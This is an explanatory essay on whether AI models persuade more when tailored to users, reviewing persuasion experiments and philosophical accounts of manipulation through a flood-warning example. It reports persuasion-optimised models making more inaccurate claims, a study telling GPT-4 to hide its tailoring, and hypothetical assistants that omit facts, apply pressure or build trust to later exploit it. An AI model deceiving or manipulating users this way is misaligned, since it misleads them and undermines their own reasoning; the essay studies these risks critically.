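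If wrong guesses about users' values make a message less persuasive, they reduce the average gain from matching. Suppose, using invented figures, that a correct guess raises agreement by 4 points out of 100 and a wrong one lowers it by 4. An assistant that infers distrust of government from a rural address, and is right seven times in ten, would raise agreement by 1.6 points on average (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4), compared with 4 points if it knew each user's values. Three users in ten would get a less persuasive warning than the plain one.

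### Moral arguments can harden opinions

A successful moral argument may also have the side effect of making people see the issue as a moral one. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tried to turn Americans against new technologies in three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 participants. The first experiment concerned crime surveillance, and the other two hiring algorithms. Some participants read moral arguments, for example that the technology was harmful or biased. Others read practical arguments that it was expensive and inefficient, and a third group read only a neutral description.

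The moral and practical arguments were about equally persuasive. Compared with the neutral description, they lowered support by 0.42 to 0.78 standard deviations. But people who read a moral argument also came to see their opinion as more a matter of right and wrong, by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations, while those who read the practical argument came to see it as less so, by 0.10 to 0.20.

In the third experiment, participants also played a bargaining game with real money at stake. Each participant was paired with someone who held the opposite view, and both chose one of six policies, from using the hiring algorithm fully to not using it at all. They could make a deal only if they chose the same policy, and each policy split the payoff differently. People who had read the moral argument conceded 0.16 standard deviations less to their opponent than people who had read the neutral description.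 Those who had read the practical argument conceded about as much as the neutral group.

This is a small effect, and the other evidence on compromise was mixed. The moral argument increased support for a politician who refused to compromise, but did not clearly reduce support for one who was willing to. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also compared moral arguments with practical ones, so they did not test the effect of matching an argument to a person's values. *Green and Good?* tested matching and found little sign that it made people angrier at those who disagreed with them about the environment.

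Stronger conviction can be good, since people who see an issue in moral terms also take part in politics more. But it could hurt someone who has to reach agreements with neighbors. Suppose an assistant persuades the householder to flood-proof by arguing that self-reliant people don't depend on public works. A month later, the town asks residents to share the cost of a levee that would protect the house better than anything the householder could build alone. The householder may refuse because they now see the matter as one of principle. An argument about repair bills might have persuaded them just as well without making the levee harder to accept.

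### What the experiments seldom measure

Nearly all of these studies measure how far people agree with a position or intend to act on it, often minutes after reading the message. A few follow behavior for longer. *From Gulf to Bridge* cites a study in which appeals to loyalty, authority and purity increased conservatives' recycling, with effects that lasted 14 weeks. But people can go along with a message by recycling more without understanding the problem any better.

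A warning can persuade people without making their estimates of the risk more accurate. Suppose the best estimate is a 26% chance of a flood during the mortgage, and two householders read the same matched message. One raises their estimate from 5% to 20%, and the other from 60% to 75%. A study of persuasion would count these 15-point increases as equal successes, although the second householder is now further from the best estimate.

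To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare people's answers with the best available estimate. If people made many forecasts, researchers could also check their calibration, or how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. *Green and Good?* came a little closer to this than most studies by asking whether the message was informative, but people can feel informed without having learned anything true.

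Researchers also seldom tell participants in these experiments that a message was chosen to fit them and ask whether they mind. Some people might appreciate the effort. A householder might mind, though, if they learned that the assistant chose the word "self-reliance" because of complaints they had typed months earlier.

### Why success cannot show that a frame was fair

Matching can help opposite sides. Feinberg and Willer used it to move conservatives toward a liberal policy on health care and liberals toward a conservative one on military spending. Someone could just as easily use it to tell the householder that independent people don't let officials frighten them about rivers, and that message might work even if the river was dangerous.

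A frame can also persuade by adding a factual claim. The argument for military spending seems to have worked because it convinced liberals that the military reduces inequality. Whether using this argument was fair to them depends partly on whether the military does reduce inequality, and researchers can't learn that by measuring liberals' support for the military.

In the 2013 environmental experiment, the purity text was about contamination, but it also increased conservatives' belief in global warming, and their disgust partly accounted for its effects. The text may have made people more willing to accept evidence they already had. The results also fit a less favorable explanation, that disgust at garbage led them to a true belief about the climate without giving them a reason for it.

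A measure of persuasion also doesn't include harm to other people. The health care argument persuaded conservatives by presenting people without insurance as a source of infection. Someone could support the policy and still object to winning support for it that way.

Only two of the thirty choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed had prediction intervals entirely above zero. Giving more evidence had an average effect of 0.23, and a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe had an average effect of 0.29. In disrupt-then-reframe, the seller briefly confuses the buyer, for instance by stating a price in pennies, and then immediately calls the offer a bargain. Judging a message's fairness by how well it persuades would therefore rank this technique above giving more evidence.

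## Does AI persuade more when it knows who it is talking to?

AI systems can change people's opinions, and personal information about the listener seems to make them slightly more persuasive. In the largest experiment, this information added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. Telling the AI to use moral reframing worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive. The AI was most persuasive when it filled the conversation with factual claims, but the most persuasive versions also tended to get more of those claims wrong.

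### How persuasive is AI in general?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 AI models. The researchers told the model to persuade the person of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved them 9.4 points toward the model's position, compared with people who had no such conversation. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

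Elections are a harder test, since most voters already have a preference. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), people exchanged a few rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. About 2,300 people took part in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. The American conversations increased support for the AI's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on people's choice of candidate at less than one percentage point. But these participants had agreed to take part in a study and, as Nature Asia (2025)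 points out, knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas voters at home can simply end the conversation.

AI also does well against skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions.

To measure how much more persuasive an AI is when it knows its listener, researchers have to compare the same AI with and without personal information about that listener. None of these figures measures that difference.

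### What does personal data add?

The most quoted figure on personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

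Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | -15.7% | -42.2% to +23.0% |
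| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | -16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the last row doesn't mean that 81% more people changed their minds. If a human opponent had a 40% chance of bringing someone to a given level of agreement, an 81.2% increase in the odds would raise that chance to 55%.

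The 81.2% also combines the effect of personal data with the effect of using an AI, because it compares an AI that had the data with a human who had none. The odds were 48.7% higher when GPT-4 had the data than when it didn't (1.812 / 1.219 is about 1.49), but the confidence interval runs from -2.9% to +127.6%. With only about 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the experiment was too small to tell whether the data helped a lot or not at all.

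The original article reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed in *Author Correction* in September 2026. The 81.2% figure is still cited as the benefit of personalization, for example in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction.

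Larger experiments have found a small effect or none. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing a conversation:

- They gave the model the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it.
- They trained the model on earlier conversations, together with those participants' ratings, explanations and nine further details, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model to use all this information to choose the most persuasive reply.

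Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The effect is probably real, but it is only about a twentieth of the 9.4-point effect of the average conversation. No single method added more than one point.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about teachers' political views in the classroom. Its messages moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and messages tailored to the individual did not clearly do better than generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so they could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

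In the Polish election experiment, the standard version of the AI tailored its arguments to the participant, and another version did not. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, removing the personalization did not significantly reduce the AI's effect on support for its candidate. Lin and colleagues report one exception in the supplement. Among Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters, the stated likelihood of voting was 4.4 points higher when the tailored AI argued for him than when the AI argued for his opponent. This difference disappeared without the tailoring. The same did not happen among his opponent's supporters, and the researchers tested many such combinations, so the result may be due to chance. Another possibility is that personal details are better at motivating people who already agree than at persuading people who don't.

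### Does matching values help?

Most of the personal data in these experiments was demographic or political. A person's age and party at best hint at their values, so we can learn little from these experiments about how persuasive an assistant is when it knows what its user cares about.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write five speeches in favor of climate action, each appealing to one of the five moral concerns in moral foundations theory. Then 192 people divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who scored higher on loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the speech that appealed to that concern. Care and purity showed no clear match.

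In a later test, 196 people read the speeches one at a time and said how much they would donate, up to $100, to the politician giving each one. More liberal participants favored the speeches about care and fairness over the others, but only by about $2 for each standard deviation of liberalism. When another 320 people read one speech each, they rated a matching speech as more effective but did not clearly offer more money.

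A few months after this work appeared, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) seemed to contradict it in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote 200-word arguments for 8,587 Americans, using one to nine true facts about each reader, false facts, or none. Arguments using true facts increased agreement by 4.83 points and arguments using no facts about the reader by 6.20, a difference that could have been due to chance. Arguments using false facts increased it by only 3.12 points, clearly less than arguments using none.

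The two sets of results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. In the climate tests, Matz and colleagues compared a speech that fit the reader's values with speeches that fit someone else's. Hackenburg and Margetts also compared tailored arguments with a good generic one. If a bad fit puts people off and a good fit adds little, a matching speech will persuade more than a mismatched one but no more than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for charity appeals. Messages tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently raised less money than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies.

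The researchers also measured different things. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive a message was, while Hackenburg and Margetts asked what they thought about the issue after reading the message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people can think better of a message without changing their attitudes. Similarly, in experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but didn't consistently change what they gave to charity.

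Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, replied that demographic facts were too crude and that psychological traits would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain this information. Both points may be right, because a person's party can predict their view of a policy well without showing which argument would change their mind.

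Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of an appeal to values as part of their 2025 experiments. They randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, including one to use moral reframing, one to provide facts and evidence, and a basic one that was only "Be as persuasive as you can". Models instructed to provide facts moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

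This counts against the idea that AI is especially good at persuading people through their values. But a model told to appeal to someone's values can still get them wrong, so the result doesn't show what perfect matching would do. Moral appeals may also have left less room for facts. Instructions that led the models to make more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points.

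This suggests that an assistant would persuade the householder more by explaining the river records than by praising self-reliance. But participants in these experiments on personalization judged policies, candidates, products and appeals for climate action. None of the experiments worded an uncertain forecast, like the 26% chance of a flood, to suit participants' worldviews, or checked whether they understood the figure or how uncertain it was.

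The results may not carry over to other kinds of warning either. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites the GPT-4 debates and the election conversations but cautions against applying their effect sizes to medical advice. A householder who asks about flooding wants to know the answer, unlike many people who argue with a chatbot about a candidate they dislike. That might make the householder easier to persuade, or more careful to check what the chatbot says.

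### Answering the person's own reasons

An assistant can also adapt to what a person has said about the subject, rather than to the kind of person they are. In 2024, Thomas Costello and two colleagues tested this on conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo replied to that evidence with counter-evidence over three rounds of conversation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, cites the result as a sign that AI can have large and lasting effects on beliefs that people consider important.

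Suppose the householder says, "This house has been dry for forty years, so it must be safe." An assistant could reply that a house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 67% chance of staying dry for forty years (0.99 to the power of 40), so forty dry years are likely even in a high-risk zone. This reply is highly personal because it answers the householder's own argument, but it doesn't depend on their politics. It would be just as relevant to a neighbor who trusts the government and made the same argument.

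Much of the AI's persuasive effect in such conversations seems to come from the evidence it presents. In the Canadian election experiment, talking to an AI that supported Pierre Poilievre raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gain was 2.5 points. In Poland, the AI arguing for Karol Nawrocki increased people's preference for him by 5.2 points when it could use facts and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 when it could not.

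It is less clear how much it helps to aim the evidence at the person's own reasons. One personalization method in the British experiments gave the model people's written explanations of their views, and it added less than a point. However, participants could state their reasons in every conversation, so even the "non-personalized" AI could respond to them. That may partly explain why talking with an AI was more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. But Argyle and colleagues found that a six-turn conversation with GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a single message.

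An assistant can answer someone's reasons unfairly. It could rebut the householder's weakest argument and ignore the strongest, which might be that the town raised the riverbank last year. It could also cite false evidence.

### Why do the most persuasive versions make more mistakes?

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims, using an AI with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% of them accurate. But accuracy fell in several of the conditions that made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

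The researchers also estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalization would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. In these conditions, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The overall average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person would therefore get six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

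Training a model to persuade could produce this result without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Accuracy affected the choice only if it made a reply more persuasive. If people respond to long lists of facts and rarely check them, this process will favor long lists. A model with only six solid facts about a river will probably add weaker claims to reach twenty.

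On two open models, one small and one large, selecting replies this way made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive on average and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. But the falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell further but it did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election studies, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

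A developer could reduce the errors by using the same process to reject replies that fail a fact check, though the AI might then make fewer claims and persuade people less. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations increased accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

Telling an AI to be truthful does not guarantee accuracy either. Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stick to the facts, but Vargiu and Nai report that the ones supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than the ones supporting left-leaning candidates in every country tested. An assistant may know less about the arguments that suit one worldview than about those that suit another, so matching an answer to a user's worldview could make it less accurate. If the assistant has good data on federal flood insurance and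 poor data on private flood defenses, an answer that favors private solutions to please the householder may contain more mistakes.

### Scale, memory and private conversations

Even if knowing the listener adds only half a point, that small average effect can matter when one system talks to a very large number of people. Suppose a slanted wording changes one decision in 200 (an invented figure). An insurance broker who used it with 200 clients would change one decision, while an assistant that used it with 100 million people would change 500,000.

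Human advisers also slant what they say, but in different directions, so some of their influence cancels out. A widely used assistant could push everyone the same way, including by mistake. Scale multiplies good advice too, and half a million people who protected their homes because of an accurate warning would be better off. Scale therefore raises the stakes of adapting a message, but it doesn't determine whether adapting it is fair.

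AI also removes much of the cost of targeting, since a campaign no longer has to pay people to write a separate message for each kind of voter. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, warned of a "manipulation machine" that could infer people's personalities from the text they read and target their vulnerabilities without human help. The later experiments suggest that targeting would make such a machine's messages only somewhat more persuasive, and by less than many people feared. The messages could still persuade, since generic AI messages already do.

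Memory of past conversations might make personalization more effective than it has been so far. Most experiments on AI persuasion use a single session, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for research on repeated exposure. An assistant with a record of two years of conversations with a householder could have much better information than six facts from a survey. The record might show that the householder ignored three reminders about insurance but acted at once when a neighbor's cellar flooded. The assistant could also try different appeals over time and keep the ones that worked.

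This could help the householder, because an assistant with a record of what they have said has less need to guess from their address or age. It also creates an imbalance, since the assistant may have information about which appeals the householder finds hard to resist, while the householder knows little about how its wording is chosen.

Tailoring is harder to notice in private conversations. When a politician promises different things to different towns, journalists can compare the speeches. But two neighbors who ask an assistant about the river will rarely compare its answers, and neither can see what it left out for the other. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* similarly argues that a search engine's ranked results are easier to inspect than an answer a chatbot has adapted to one user. Tailoring can also be deliberately hidden. In the 2024 experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts told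 GPT-4 not to let readers notice that it was tailoring its message to them, partly because voters tend to disapprove of the practice.

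## What makes an influence manipulative?

Telling an AI to hide its tailoring from readers sounds manipulative, and some philosophers think an influence is manipulative because it is hidden. Others think manipulation is tricking people, pressuring them, interfering with their reasoning, or not caring whether they see good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, describes these accounts and the difficulties with each.

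Definitions of manipulation start from the shared idea that it is neither coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable choice, nor rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence for them to assess. But some innocent behavior is also neither. A job candidate who wears a good suit to an interview isn't coercing anyone, and the suit is poor evidence of what the candidate is usually like. A definition therefore has to distinguish manipulation from innocent influence of this kind.

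To compare the definitions, suppose the householder asks whether the river is likely to reach the house. The assistant remembers the householder's complaints about waiting for officials and opens with "A house that's ready for a flood doesn't have to wait for anyone's help." It then gives the 1% yearly chance, the 26% chance over the mortgage and the range of 14% to 45%. It also covers repair bills, the danger to life, the short river record and the available options. Everything it says is true, and only the opening sentence depends on the householder's values.

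The choice of how to open a warning can still be manipulative, even though every warning has to open with something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway car who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a job rival out the door just as it closes.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition fits gaslighting, in which someone makes another person doubt their own judgment, because gaslighting tends to fail once the target notices it. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) points out that the definition also clearly separates manipulation from coercion, because people generally know when someone is threatening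 them.

But plenty of manipulation is done openly. Parents know when a teenager is nagging them for a phone, and most people recognize a guilt trip. Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that if the parents can't resist, the teenager has coerced them, and if they can resist but give in, they have acted on a bad reason. This reply saves the definition by denying that nagging is ever manipulation, which is hard to accept. The definition also needs to exclude some hidden influences, since a patient under anesthetic is unaware of what the nurse is doing, and the nurse isn't manipulating anyone.

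Whether the flood warning counts as manipulative depends on what has to be hidden. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) lists three possibilities: the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or how the message came about. The householder knows that the assistant is answering their question, but may not know that the first sentence is based on a complaint they typed in March. If they can ask why the assistant put it that way and get a true answer, they could easily become aware of the influence, and the warning is not manipulative on this account. If the developer has told the assistant not to disclose the tailoring, the warning probably is manipulative. An assistant that is willing to explain its wording but can't trace where it came from falls between these two cases.

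Klenk also objects on moral grounds. If manipulation stops being manipulation once the target notices it, the obvious remedy is to train people to notice, which puts the burden on them rather than on whoever is influencing them.

### Trickery

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago uses hints and suspicions to persuade Othello that his wife has been unfaithful. Othello eventually takes a misplaced handkerchief as proof and murders her. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, takes Iago as a model and defines manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray.

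On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them.

Noggle judges manipulation by the speaker's own view of the ideals, for the same reason that lying depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely says that the earth is flat is mistaken but isn't lying. Likewise, someone who vividly describes starving children because they sincerely think the listener gives that suffering too little weight isn't manipulating the listener, even though the appeal is to feelings. Noggle accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up fear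 isn't manipulating anyone either, though the racist does wrong in another way.

Claudia Mills and Anne Barnhill define manipulation more narrowly. For Mills, a manipulator knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Barnhill adds that the influence typically works against the target's self-interest, or probably does so in the case at hand. Suppose an assistant's warning frightens the householder far more than a 26% chance warrants, and they buy protection that they did need. This is manipulation on Noggle's account, but it may not be on Barnhill's, because the fright benefited the householder.

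The original warning is not trickery under any of these versions. Managing without help is a real benefit of preparing for a flood, and it is relevant to the householder's decision. Mills would object only if the speaker privately thought independence was a bad reason to flood-proof. The political theorist Keith Dowding would rule out any reason the speaker doesn't accept.

The trouble with trickery as a general definition is that some manipulators don't seem to be leading anyone astray. The nagging teenager isn't trying to give the parents a false belief. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, adds the manager of a school cafeteria who puts the healthy food where students are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat better, not to reason badly, yet Klenk considers this manipulation. (Not everyone does.)

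Noggle's 2025 book extends the account to cover pressure. It describes manipulation as getting people to make mistakes, including acting against their own better judgment. A parent who gives in to nagging and buys the phone, while still thinking it a bad idea, makes that kind of mistake. But after two weeks of nagging, buying the phone might be sensible, and then it is hard to see what mistake the parent made.

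### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treat pressure as central to manipulation in a 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but feels intimidated and takes it to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden and her coauthors treat such cases, which lie between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

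Defining manipulation as pressure covers nagging, sulking and peer pressure, but not Iago, who misleads Othello without pressuring him to do anything. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as one kind of manipulation rather than as a definition.

The flood warning puts no pressure on the householder, who can ignore it without displeasing anyone. A small change in wording could add pressure. "Someone as self-reliant as you wouldn't leave this undone" makes the householder's self-image depend on raising the furnace, whereas "A house that's ready doesn't have to wait for help" only describes a consequence. Both sentences appeal to self-reliance, so the choice of value can't explain why only the first applies pressure. An assistant with a memory could also apply pressure by bringing up the furnace in every conversation until the householder gives in.

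### Interfering with reasons

Manipulation can work through a person's reasoning, as when Iago counts on Othello to think hard about what he is told. Philosophers have often said that manipulation bypasses reason, but the only clear examples are hypnosis and subliminal messages, which most manipulators don't use. Massimo Renzo proposed in 2025 that manipulators exploit people's reasoning instead. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

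Values framing can lead people to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose one householder raises the furnace because a flood is fairly likely and would leave them dependent on other people, which is a good reason. Another raises it because the talk of independence flattered them, and would have done the same if the chance of a flood had been one in ten thousand. On Renzo's account, the assistant manipulated the second householder if it was aiming for that reaction, even though the house is now safer. The original warning gives the probability and ties the value to it, so it helps the householder respond to a reason they have.

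It is less clear which reasons count. Suppose only a levee shared with the town could protect the house, but the householder believes a raised furnace would be enough. Independence is then a reason to raise the furnace given what the householder believes, but not given the facts. An assistant that knew that only the levee would work and praised the raised furnace anyway would be misleading the householder, whichever reasons count. If it didn't know, whether it was manipulative depends on whose view of the reasons matters, and the account must settle that before anyone can apply it to such a case.

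### Not caring about reasons

Klenk focuses on what manipulators fail to consider rather than what they intend. On this view, which Klenk first called carelessness and later indifference, influence is manipulative when it aims at some effect but the method wasn't chosen in order to show people their reasons. Showing someone a reason means helping them act on it because they recognize it, which can involve emotion as well as argument.

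The account works best in cases where nobody planned to trick anyone. A site owner might let software test several page designs and automatically keep the one that sells the most subscriptions. If the winning design makes it exhausting to cancel, the site is manipulating its customers, even though the owner only asked for sales. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives a similar example of a video site's "watch next" button, where the system picks whatever holds attention, regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch.

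On this account, whether the flood warning is manipulative depends on why its wording was chosen, not on the wording itself. The warning is fine if the assistant mentioned independence to help the householder see how a flood would affect something they care about, but manipulative if a system tried a dozen openings and kept this one only because it got more people to spend money. The reward model in the British persuasion experiments worked in much the same way as that system.

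Klenk's account may be too broad. Klenk uses the example of a suit worn to a job interview to show that not all influence between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. But the candidate presumably chose the suit because it works, which looks like indifference in Klenk's sense. Klenk could reply that the suit shows the interviewer a reason, perhaps that the candidate takes the job seriously. However, the more loosely we interpret "showing a reason", the fewer cases the account will classify as manipulation.

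### Doing without a definition

In *Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday idea. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and argues that an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms a government should regulate. His applications include AI, deepfakes and "sludge" (deliberately making an action harder than it needs to be). In earlier work, he counted an influence as manipulative to the extent that it didn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect. The flood warning does well by that standard because it gives the householder a lot to think about.

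Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks manipulation comes in degrees. In his view, an influence is more manipulative the more it has features such as exploiting a psychological weakness, being hard to see through, or differing from what people would expect in the situation. An opening based on a half-forgotten complaint might be a little hard to see through and a little unexpected.

Barnhill has pointed out a practical advantage of giving up on a single definition. People who disagree about the word "manipulation" can still name the feature that bothers them and ask whether it is a problem. Joining all the definitions with "or" doesn't help, though. Defining manipulation as hidden influence wrongly counts some influences as manipulative, and any combined definition that includes it will count them too.

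### Can good reasons manipulate?

Several of these accounts tie manipulation to some failure in the target's thinking. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that no such failure is necessary, and that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons and sound arguments.

Gorin reaches this conclusion by ruling out alternatives. Manipulation doesn't always bypass reasoning, since manipulators often rely on their targets to draw a conclusion. It doesn't always induce states that disrupt reasoning either, because a doctor can manipulate a calm patient by exploiting how a survival figure sounds. Perhaps it always prevents people from acting on their own values.

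Gorin's counterexample is Jacques, who believes that life would be meaningless without God and that a meaningless life isn't worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence, expecting him to kill himself, and Jacques does. James matches his arguments to Jacques's deepest convictions and lets him draw the conclusion himself, without disrupting his reasoning.

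Gorin uses two more cases to answer the possible objection that Jacques had no good reason to die, whatever he believed, and that manipulation always steers people away from what they really have reason to do.

In *Trust Me*, a speaker plans to tell a listener an outrageous lie in two months. The speaker prepares by spending those months offering sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that are easy to check. Then the speaker has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the speaker was manipulating the listener all along, even though every reason the speaker gave was good.

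In *Global Warming*, a presidential candidate named Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, but knows she can't win by centering her campaign on them. She adopts whatever positions the polls favor on other issues and argues for them well. She wins, then begins cutting emissions aggressively against the wishes of most of her voters. Gorin adds that the popular policies may have been the right ones, so that people had good reason to vote for them.

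Both cases rest on an idea that Gorin adapts from Mills. Mills observed that manipulators treat reasons as tools for producing an effect, so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin reverses the point, arguing that someone who cares only about the effect will also use good reasons whenever they are effective.

*Trust Me* is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must actually damage the target's reasoning. The listener's trust was reasonable, and it wasn't misplaced, because the speaker never told the lie. But the speaker wanted the listener to believe that the honesty would continue, which the speaker thought was false. This is trickery on Noggle's account, which depends on what the speaker was trying to do. So the case is not a counterexample to every account that links manipulation to bad reasoning.

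*Global Warming* is weaker. Green's voters didn't know what she was running for, and that mattered to their choice. Suppose she had said, "I'm running to cut emissions, but I'll also carry out these other policies, and here are the arguments for them." Her motive and arguments would be the same, yet it is hard to see any manipulation. The original campaign seems to have been wrong because she concealed her aim, not because she used good reasons for effect. This also counts somewhat against the indifference account, on which an open but calculating Green could still be a manipulator.

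Gorin's argument therefore shows that an influence can be manipulative even if every statement in it is true and well supported. It doesn't show that choosing a good reason because it will work is manipulative by itself.

An assistant that never says anything false could still manipulate the householder by leaving things out. It could also give them excellent river data for a year so that its developer can later use their trust to sell them overpriced insurance. Checking each reply for accuracy wouldn't reveal this plan, because the evidence would be in the developer's intentions or in the pattern of replies over the year. A true flood warning with no such plan behind it isn't like *Trust Me*, even if it makes the householder trust the assistant more.

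### Does manipulation require intent?

Noggle thinks manipulation requires intent, partly because a rule against it is only useful if people can tell when they are breaking it. Marcia Baron and Kate Manne require less. Baron thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do something and to be reckless about how, even if the manipulator is unaware of that aim. Manne describes a woman named Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Manne suggests that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to.

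Whether manipulation requires intent is a practical question for AI systems. Philosophers dispute whether these systems have intentions at all, and a system may influence people in ways its designers never foresaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that AI systems don't manipulate. One could also say that they manipulate only in a loose sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

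*Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, a 2022 chapter by Klenk, starts instead from the person being influenced. It argues that people can be victims of manipulation by a technology, whether or not the technology has intentions, if an injustice explains their behavior in the right way.

Klenk's indifference account defines manipulation by an influence's function rather than the intention behind it. The function of a hard-to-cancel subscription is to lock customers in, because that effect explains why the design exists, whatever any designer intended. For an assistant, the question is which effect led training to favor a certain kind of opening. The function of such openings is at least partly to show reasons if people rated them highly because they made the risk clearer, but not if training favored them because they sold flood barriers.

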